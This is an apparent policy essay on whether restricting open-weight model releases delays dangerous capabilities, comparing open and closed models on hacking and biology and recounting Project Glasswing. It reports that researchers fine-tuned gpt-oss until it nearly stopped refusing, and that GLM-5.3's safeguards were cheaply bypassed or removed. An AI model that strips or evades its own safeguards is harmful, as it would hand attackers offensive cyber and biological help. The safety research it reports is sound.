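CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test that asks models to fix real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about six points. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a gap of about 36 points. PortBench may be harder, which would also widen the gap, but CAISI was confident enough to correct Z.ai's own account. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding,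 which would make the lag about two months. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

SemiAnalysis's analysts also saw a possible difference between test scores and usefulness in practice. On their own tests, Kimi K3 may have beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was less than two months old when Moonshot published K3's weights. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly, they say, because test scores are an imperfect guide to real work.

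A model may also score well because its training data included the answers. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. It reviewed the successful runs and found that in roughly 80% of them, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code memorized during training. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change by comparison, without much skill at finding flaws. In some of those runs, though, the memorized code only supported a finding the model had already made. Help Net Security adds that Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Contamination therefore distorts the measured lag only to the extent that it helps open or closed models more, and Irregular's result does not settle which it helps more.

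The lag tends to be longer on longer tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks. One explanation is that small differences in reliability on each step compound into large differences over a whole task. A model that completes each step of an attack 95% of the time will complete 32 steps in a row about 19% of the time, while one that completes each step 98% of the time will do so about 52% of the time.

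AISI is cautious about this difference, though, because it has fewer simulations than narrow tasks and treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are even weaker evidence of how either model would do against a well-protected company.

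The gap varies widely even within hacking. According to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An index that gives more weight to finding flaws will show a shorter lag.

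Evaluators may also fail to get a model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its maths tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. On the cyber tasks, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A criminal group with time to spare could try to improve performance by adjusting the prompts or training the model further.

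The lag might also look shorter in a comparison at equal cost. AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, but GLM-5.2's tokens are cheaper. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at list prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker could run GLM-5.2 about two and a half times as often for the same money.

Release dates are another source of error. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. American developers may spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones do. If a closed developer waits three months after training and an open one waits two weeks, a four-month lag between the releases means a lag of six and a half months between the finished models.

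The best dates for measuring the lag depend on the purpose of the measurement. The end of training is best for judging how fast one developer can reproduce another's work. But defenders don't know about an unreleased model unless its developer tells them, so their window to prepare starts with the announcement or release. It ends when attackers can download the open model's weights, which may be later than that model's launch. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said it would hold the weights back for two more weeks of safety work. Two weeks is more than a tenth of a four-month window.

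Averages can also hide sudden changes. In Epoch AI's data, the gap was about 6 points after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. It grew to 9.5 points by early March because Google and OpenAI released stronger closed models, while no better open-weight model appeared until April. Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models.

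A government would restrict weights because of particular dangerous skills, and those may appear in one jump. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag AISI found, four to seven months, measures how quickly open-weight models had reached the level before that jump, and AISI says it does not predict whether they will repeat the jump. Open developers could take much longer than average to match a hard new skill, but could match an easy one in a few weeks.

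### Open models and foreign models

The measured lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, but a country considering a restriction needs to know how far foreign open-weight models are behind its own models. The two lags are similar only while the leading open-weight models are foreign, as they were for the United States throughout 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, and Tom's Hardware still ranked a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first in November. The lead was less secure among smaller models, where Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored the same as a comparable model from Alibaba.

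In July 2024 the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which an American restriction could have stopped. Epoch AI found that it had eliminated the gap between open and closed models. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 the day after Llama's release. In test results collected by Epoch AI, Mistral's model scored 49% on GPQA Diamond and Llama scored 51%, a difference well within the margin of error. The foreign lag was therefore also short, at least on one test. The usual figures could not have shown this because they measure the lag between open and closed models. If an American company took the lead again, they would understate how far behind foreign open-weight models were.

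Comparisons between countries can instead understate how far behind open-weight models are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Those figures cover Chinese AI as a whole, but Chinese developers don't release the weights of every model. Alibaba, for instance, offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service. If the best Chinese model is closed, an attacker who needs weights has to wait longer than the national lag.

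### Biology

The lag in cyber capabilities is no guide to the lag in biology, where the danger is that a model could help someone make a pathogen. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The skills differ, and developers train them differently. A program can check whether an exploit works, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, but nobody can check a laboratory procedure as easily.

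CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions. It answered a larger share of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but a smaller share than other Chinese models did. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result concerns GLM-5.2's safeguards and can't be used to estimate how many months it is behind the American models.

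CAISI's science results come a little closer to measuring ability. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. But CAISI did not report biology scores separately, and solving olympiad problems is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. An uplift trial would measure that ability better. It would give some novices an open-weight model and others an older closed one, then compare how well each group carried out a safe stand-in for the dangerous procedure.

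## How much delay would a restriction itself cause?

A restriction on publishing weights delays a capability only if a domestic developer would otherwise have released it openly before any foreign developer did. For most of 2026, no American developer seemed likely to do that, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. A US restriction would therefore have caused almost no delay in general capability, even though open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It could have caused several months of delay if an American company had planned to release the weights of a model close to the frontier.

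### Calculating the delay

Let $t_P$ be the date on which a domestic developer would have published weights with a given capability, and $t_F$ the date on which the first holdout publishes weights that match them. The delay is

$$D = \max(0,\ t_F - t_P)$$

Suppose an American company finishes the first model with some new capability on 1 January, and a developer in a country without restrictions is the first to release the weights of an equally capable model, on 1 July. The foreign lag is six months. The delay caused by an American restriction depends on what American developers would have done during those six months without it.

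| What the American developer would have done | First public weights without a restriction | First public weights with one | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the new model at once | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
| Publish an equal model in September | 1 July | 1 July | None |
| Keep the new model closed to sell access to it | 1 July | 1 July | None |
| Keep it closed at first, then publish on 1 May | 1 May | 1 July | 2 months |

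Both dates refer to a particular capability, so the same release can involve a long delay for hacking and none for biology. As with the lag, a release counts from the day people can download the weights.

The delay is harder to measure than the lag. Once a restriction is in force, nobody can observe $t_P$, because the release never happens. A government has to guess it from what companies have promised or done before. Suppose American developers would have been first to publish only one new capability in ten, and the foreign lag is six months. A permanent restriction then delays the average capability by about 18 days, and almost all of that effect comes from the rare frontier release.

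### Holding back a frontier model: GPT-2

The best-known example of a developer holding back a frontier model is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. No law required OpenAI to hold it back. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version and the training data because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

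On 22 August, before OpenAI released the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. If OpenAI would otherwise have published in February, withholding the model delayed public access to one like it by a little over six months.

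OpenAI used the time mainly for research. Researchers at Cornell tested how credible readers found the model's text, a group at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it, and OpenAI trained a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in the Cornell study rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size version's 6.72. Most of what OpenAI had worried about therefore became public in August, when it released the half-size version.

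The GPT-2 case shows that a developer can gain months by waiting, but not that the months prevented much harm. It is also weak evidence of what one country could achieve alone, because Gokaslan and Cohen were in the United States and an American restriction would have bound them too. The nearest foreign equivalent to their copy was made by Connor Leahy, a student in Munich. He said in June 2019 that he had trained a copy and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original.

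Restricting a frontier model does not guarantee a long delay either. Mistral Large 2 came out a day after Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and scored about the same on GPQA Diamond, so a US ban on releasing Llama's weights would have delayed that level of performance by one day.

### Models that foreign developers have already matched

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

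They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
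|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing laboratory procedures that experts wrote for the test | Clearly ahead |

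On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of the four tests in the table and one point higher on the fourth, Tacit Knowledge. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

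These comparisons probably favor gpt-oss, because the researchers didn't give the Chinese models the same extra training. When they tested gpt-oss as released and without a browser, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. A ban on gpt-oss would therefore have caused little or no delay on most of the biology skills they measured. It might have caused some delay on troubleshooting, but the researchers didn't follow later models to see when one caught up.

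The cyber results can't be used to calculate a delay, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Hacking practice barely helped, since the model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as stopping too early or misusing its tools. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Given these results, an attacker would have lost little by waiting for an equivalent model.

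The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group also found that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough of the comparison for outsiders to see where gpt-oss was ahead.

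Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking only at how much each release adds. A series of models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single model seeming important. Two countries could produce such a series if each allowed any release that was only slightly better than the other's latest. A ban in one country would slow the series only if the other depended on that country's releases to make progress.

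Meta's Muse Glimmer, published on 10 August 2026, is a clearer example of a model whose absence would have caused no delay. It scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Artificial Analysis's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a score of 36 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had been out since January. Kimi K3 had scored 57 a few days earlier, on a slightly different version of the index.

Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer, so an attacker without a server might have wanted it anyway. But a Chinese model of similar size, Qwen3.6 27B, had already scored 38. A week later, Willison (2026) noted that its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, had scored 52.

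### When a company changes its mind

Most American frontier models in 2026 were closed because their developers earned money by selling access. A ban on publishing their weights would have changed nothing at the time, but those reasons can change quickly. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic and kept Muse Spark closed when it launched in April 2026. In August, Mark Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of the latest version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

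Neither Muse Spark 1.2 nor Muse Spark Open would have put American open weights in the lead. *Muse Spark 1.2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives that model 54 points on the company's index and gives 57 to Kimi K3, which people could already download. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's blog post, lists 39 for Muse Spark Open, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3 on a later version of the index. Meta claims to beat the Chinese models on some tasks, so a ban might have delayed open access to a few skills, but it would not have delayed access to that overall level of ability.

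Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. With those two models, he thought the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half. A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta had announced a closed model, Wonder, and claimed that it rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. If Meta's claim is right and it chose to release Wonder's weights before a Chinese developer caught up, a restriction would start to matter.

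A government could wait for such a case before passing a law, but a company may release a model very soon after deciding to. Zuckerberg gave about two months' notice that Meta would open Muse Spark. A restriction already in place would avoid that problem, but it would also regulate many releases that make no difference.

### Does withholding weights slow down foreign developers?

So far the holdout's date, $t_F$, has been fixed, but a restriction might move it later by depriving foreign developers of published weights. With the weights, a rival can continue training the model for its own purposes, study its architecture and generate as many outputs as it can afford. This makes distillation much easier, because the original developer can't ban the rival's account or hide the model's reasoning.

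If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, attackers would get its capabilities immediately, and the weights could help Chinese developers reach the next level of capability sooner. A restriction would prevent both. But publishing a weaker model such as Muse Glimmer gives Chinese developers little that they don't already have.

The 2026 lag figures already include any delay caused by withholding weights, because American companies were publishing no frontier weights when the lag was measured. Adding several months for a restriction would count that delay twice. A restriction would mostly preserve the present lag by stopping a future release from shortening it.

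A restriction could also help foreign developers by sending them customers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in July 2026 that companies everywhere wanted cheap AI they could control, and that Chinese firms were almost the only viable suppliers. Open weights can bring in money even though the download is free. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of revenue from other companies that host their models. Outside developers also improve a popular model and make it run more efficiently, as GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains.

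Nobody seems to have measured how much sooner the extra users and money would let a holdout catch up. The effect was probably modest in 2026, since Chinese companies already had most of this market and could not easily buy the advanced chips they lacked, even with more money. The effect could grow if American open models became competitive and a restriction then removed them.

### Distillation through paid access

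A ban on publishing weights does not stop a foreign developer from distilling a closed model through paid accounts. In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of doing this. Moonshot denied it and told Chinese media that Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture. GZERO Media reports that several AI researchers doubted whether the accusation was technically plausible.

American companies made more specific accusations that autumn. Anthropic said in September that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse. Also, evidence that someone collected outputs doesn't establish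 how much they improved a model.

The effect probably differs between stages of training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says defences against distillation are likely to have a nearer-term effect on some Chinese developers, because distilled data is useful for post-training. Developers often repeat this later stage of training, which refines how a model handles particular tasks, to improve a model between major releases. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with closed models that hide their reasoning.

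If distillation has kept the lag short, better account security could lengthen it without restricting open weights. A restriction would still help if a domestic company was about to publish a frontier model, because rivals could distil a published model without an account.

### Chips

There is better evidence that a shortage of computing power slows foreign releases. The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips covers data centres outside China that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. Reuters' sources said the model was behind schedule, and one of them thought the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing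 power.

Less frequent releases lengthen the wait for new open-weight capabilities, even if each model is no further behind the closed frontier when it comes out. Suppose every Moonshot flagship matches the closed frontier of four months earlier. If Moonshot releases one every six months, a new capability takes between four and ten months to appear in its open weights, or seven on average. If it releases one a year, the average is ten. Other holdouts might publish in between, in which case the wait for the first open-weight model with that capability would grow by less.

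All of this depends on anonymous sources and a rule that had only just come into force. Data centres already serving Chinese customers can continue after 17 February 2027 if the Commerce Department gives them permission, which it will decide case by case. The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba relied more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei to use its chips instead.

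Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) at low precision for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and 50 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when it runs models. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for seeing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

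Chip controls and limits on publication each change how much delay the other causes. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is six months behind the closed frontier and the best American one is eight months behind. Banning the American model causes no delay, because attackers can get the Chinese one sooner. If a chip shortage then puts the Chinese model 11 months behind, the same ban causes a delay of three months. Without the ban, attackers would get the capability from the American model after eight months, so the chip shortage would delay them by only two months instead of five.

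### Will China go on publishing?

Opponents of a unilateral restriction usually assume that China will continue to allow open releases. In July 2026 Chinese officials were reportedly discussing tighter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited or restricted technology exports.

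The draft would require an export licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. The computing threshold is the same as in the American rule of January 2025. ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), found that no Chinese model released by then was estimated to have reached that threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Only four, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because it includes measures such as how often people use a model and doesn't specify who does the ranking.

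However, the draft doesn't seem designed to stop open releases. It exempts technology that is already public. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that would let exports go ahead once they are registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an app or online service.

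A duty to register exports took effect at once, while the rest was open for comment. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open-source releases, according to a state-media account on the technology news site IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The promised automatic licences are not yet law. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note from a Beijing law firm, advises companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as already in force. Once open releases need a licence, even an automatic one, officials could refuse to grant it. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can cut off open models, though it isn't doing so now.

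The rules for hacking tools are stricter. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a ban on exporting certain AI technology that writes malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure. It describes automatic licences for restricted technologies but not for prohibited ones. It isn't clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, and in late November Akin considered the scope of the controls unsettled.

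Some Chinese developers had become more cautious by then. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive skills of their newest models and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without releasing the weights. If this continues, foreign open-weight models could take longer to match American ones on hacking than on general ability, so a US restriction could cause more delay in hacking, the skill that worries officials most.

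The draft may not be the reason for these changes. Webster thinks Alibaba probably kept an earlier Qwen model closed for business reasons, and the company later returned to publishing its largest models. Removing dangerous material from training may also achieve less than developers hope. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, although OpenAI had cut the biology-related data in its early training by about half. Hacking may be different, but the result is a reason to test these models before assuming they are safer.

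The draft could even shorten the lag for a while. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, since the controls wouldn't cover weights already public. Later, they could design models with just under two trillion parameters.

China also has strong reasons to keep publishing. Schaefer argued that a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum China had ever gained in the international technology market. Webster expects officials to step in only when they see security risks that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and can't be reduced in other ways. Because Chinese developers are about six months behind, Beijing can watch what goes wrong with American models and block a similar Chinese release if necessary. It would lose that option for any capability that an American company published first.

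If Beijing did block its strongest models, how soon a foreign equivalent of a restricted US model appeared would depend on developers in other countries. In October Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, which scored 38 on the index where Muse Spark Open scored 39, although Lambert noted that Mistral had not yet published the weights. A US restriction would then cause much delay only if France joined it.

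## What happened in 2026 when a model with strong hacking skills was held back?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a model that could turn software flaws into working attacks, and kept it from the public. Less than five months later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a model that was nearly as good at that task. In the meantime defenders found flaws much faster than before, but fixed them far more slowly than they found them, at least in open-source software, where outsiders can partly check the numbers. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument for delay, though it is an imperfect test of a restriction on weights because no law required Anthropic to hold the model back.

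### From April to August

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the system's owner doesn't want, such as run an intruder's code. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, describe the company's Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

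The company shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) dates the launch to 7 April. About 50 organisations took part at first, most of which build or maintain software that many others depend on. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

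Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. It also said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic planned to let the most important defenders work on their software before attackers could get a similar model, which is close to what Toner means by an adaptation buffer.

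Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after the launch of Glasswing. At first it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that day. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with those partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks after the announcement was 28 August, so a downloadable model with similar exploit-building skill arrived about 143 days after Mythos Preview.

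The interval may have been only about ten weeks for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* says that tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal put GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June model, in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted flaw-finding tasks. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and blaming uncritical press coverage for that belief.

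He may be right about finding flaws, but that would not make Mythos Preview ordinary. Epoch AI combined about fifteen public hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in that skill. Epoch AI does not compete with Anthropic or Z.ai, so its judgment is better evidence than Anthropic's own description. The months Anthropic gained therefore mainly delayed cheap exploits, since attackers could already get help with finding flaws for much of that time.

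Z.ai closed the gap by improving a model it already had. It said in its launch announcement that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 launched about two months after GLM-5.2. If a developer can add this much hacking skill to an existing model so quickly, others could match a particular dangerous skill much sooner than the average lag suggests.

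### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic made the most direct comparison by running both models on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kumari reports that Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts (14%) and GLM-5.3 did so in 50 (12%). Even if every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points either way, so the six extra successes could easily be luck. Z.ai's own ExploitBench figure is much higher, at 54.4%, probably because it gives credit for partial progress towards an attack.

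In an internal Anthropic test, models had to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6, too few to show which model is better. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on none, which suggests that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, though four successes is little evidence for that.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, provides some outside support. Its evaluation, published on 30 October, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

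Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws in software. In one session, the model worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention, found several unknown flaws in a browser, and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The demonstration was closer to a real attack than a benchmark is, but skilled people ran it, so we can't tell from it how often less skilled people would succeed. Fasano and colleagues also found that users could cheaply get around or remove the model's safeguards.

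Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, and its business benefits if customers and governments think powerful open-weight models are dangerous. But it had little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a cheaper rival had come to its own model. Outside researchers most need to check the claim that Claude's safeguards withstood the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's, because in that case Anthropic was grading its own product against a competitor's.

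CAISI reached a similar conclusion about capability. On 17 September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Four months before August is April, the month of Mythos Preview. CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users, so it fits a case in which the best closed models were held back. Barry's longer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, would probably put GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview overall.

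By then American developers had more capable models. GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another result for a leading closed model, 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the percentages can't be compared exactly, but the choice of tests is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 23% and 90%.

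Attacking a well-run organisation also takes more than skill at building exploits. According to Anthropic, the UK's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's simulated network attacks. GLM-5.2 had stalled about a third of the way through a 32-step simulation, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was better at such attacks but still unreliable. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August got nearly Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but probably not its ability to run a long operation.

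### What defenders found

Anthropic reported that after one month its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

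Some partners quickly fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the best examples of defenders using the window as intended, because a large company that controls its own code can patch the flaws it finds without waiting for anyone else.

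However, Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed, and outsiders could not check the total. Finders usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. This practice was a reasonable explanation for the lack of detail in May, but it is also why Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it.

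Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, the kind of freely shared code found inside many commercial products. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same proportion held for all 6,202, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

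Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical to the projects' maintainers. They had patched 75, which is 14% of those reported and about 2% of the estimated 3,900. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and 97 had been patched, according to figures from its public dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) shared with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

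Garrity repeated the count when the programme was nearly five months old, at about the time Z.ai published its weights. He used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings.

| Stage (open-source flaws of all severities) | 22 May | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | At least 2,298 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 202 in the ledger; 421 on the dashboard |
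| Fixed version installed by users | Not known | Not known |

Nobody outside Anthropic can say which count of fixes is correct. Garrity found other mismatches between Anthropic's lists and suspects that the company used AI to compile them without enough review. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, so he has an interest in showing that other people's data is poor. But his complaint is that the ledger's numbers are inconsistent, which anyone can check.

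His headline figure, that 0.8% of the findings had been fixed, makes the result look worse than it was. The 26,153 findings include false alarms and minor bugs that don't need urgent fixes, and some fixes go unrecorded because maintainers make them without a public notice. Maintainers had fixed between about 9% and 18% of the flaws that had definitely been reported to them, depending on which count of fixes is right. That was still a small share of the known flaws on the day attackers became able to download a model that could exploit such flaws.

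In April, about a week after the launch, VulnCheck found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers in the public catalogue of software flaws, and only one that explicitly named Glasswing. The usual disclosure period had barely begun, so the count is not useful evidence about the programme's success.

### Why so many flaws stayed open

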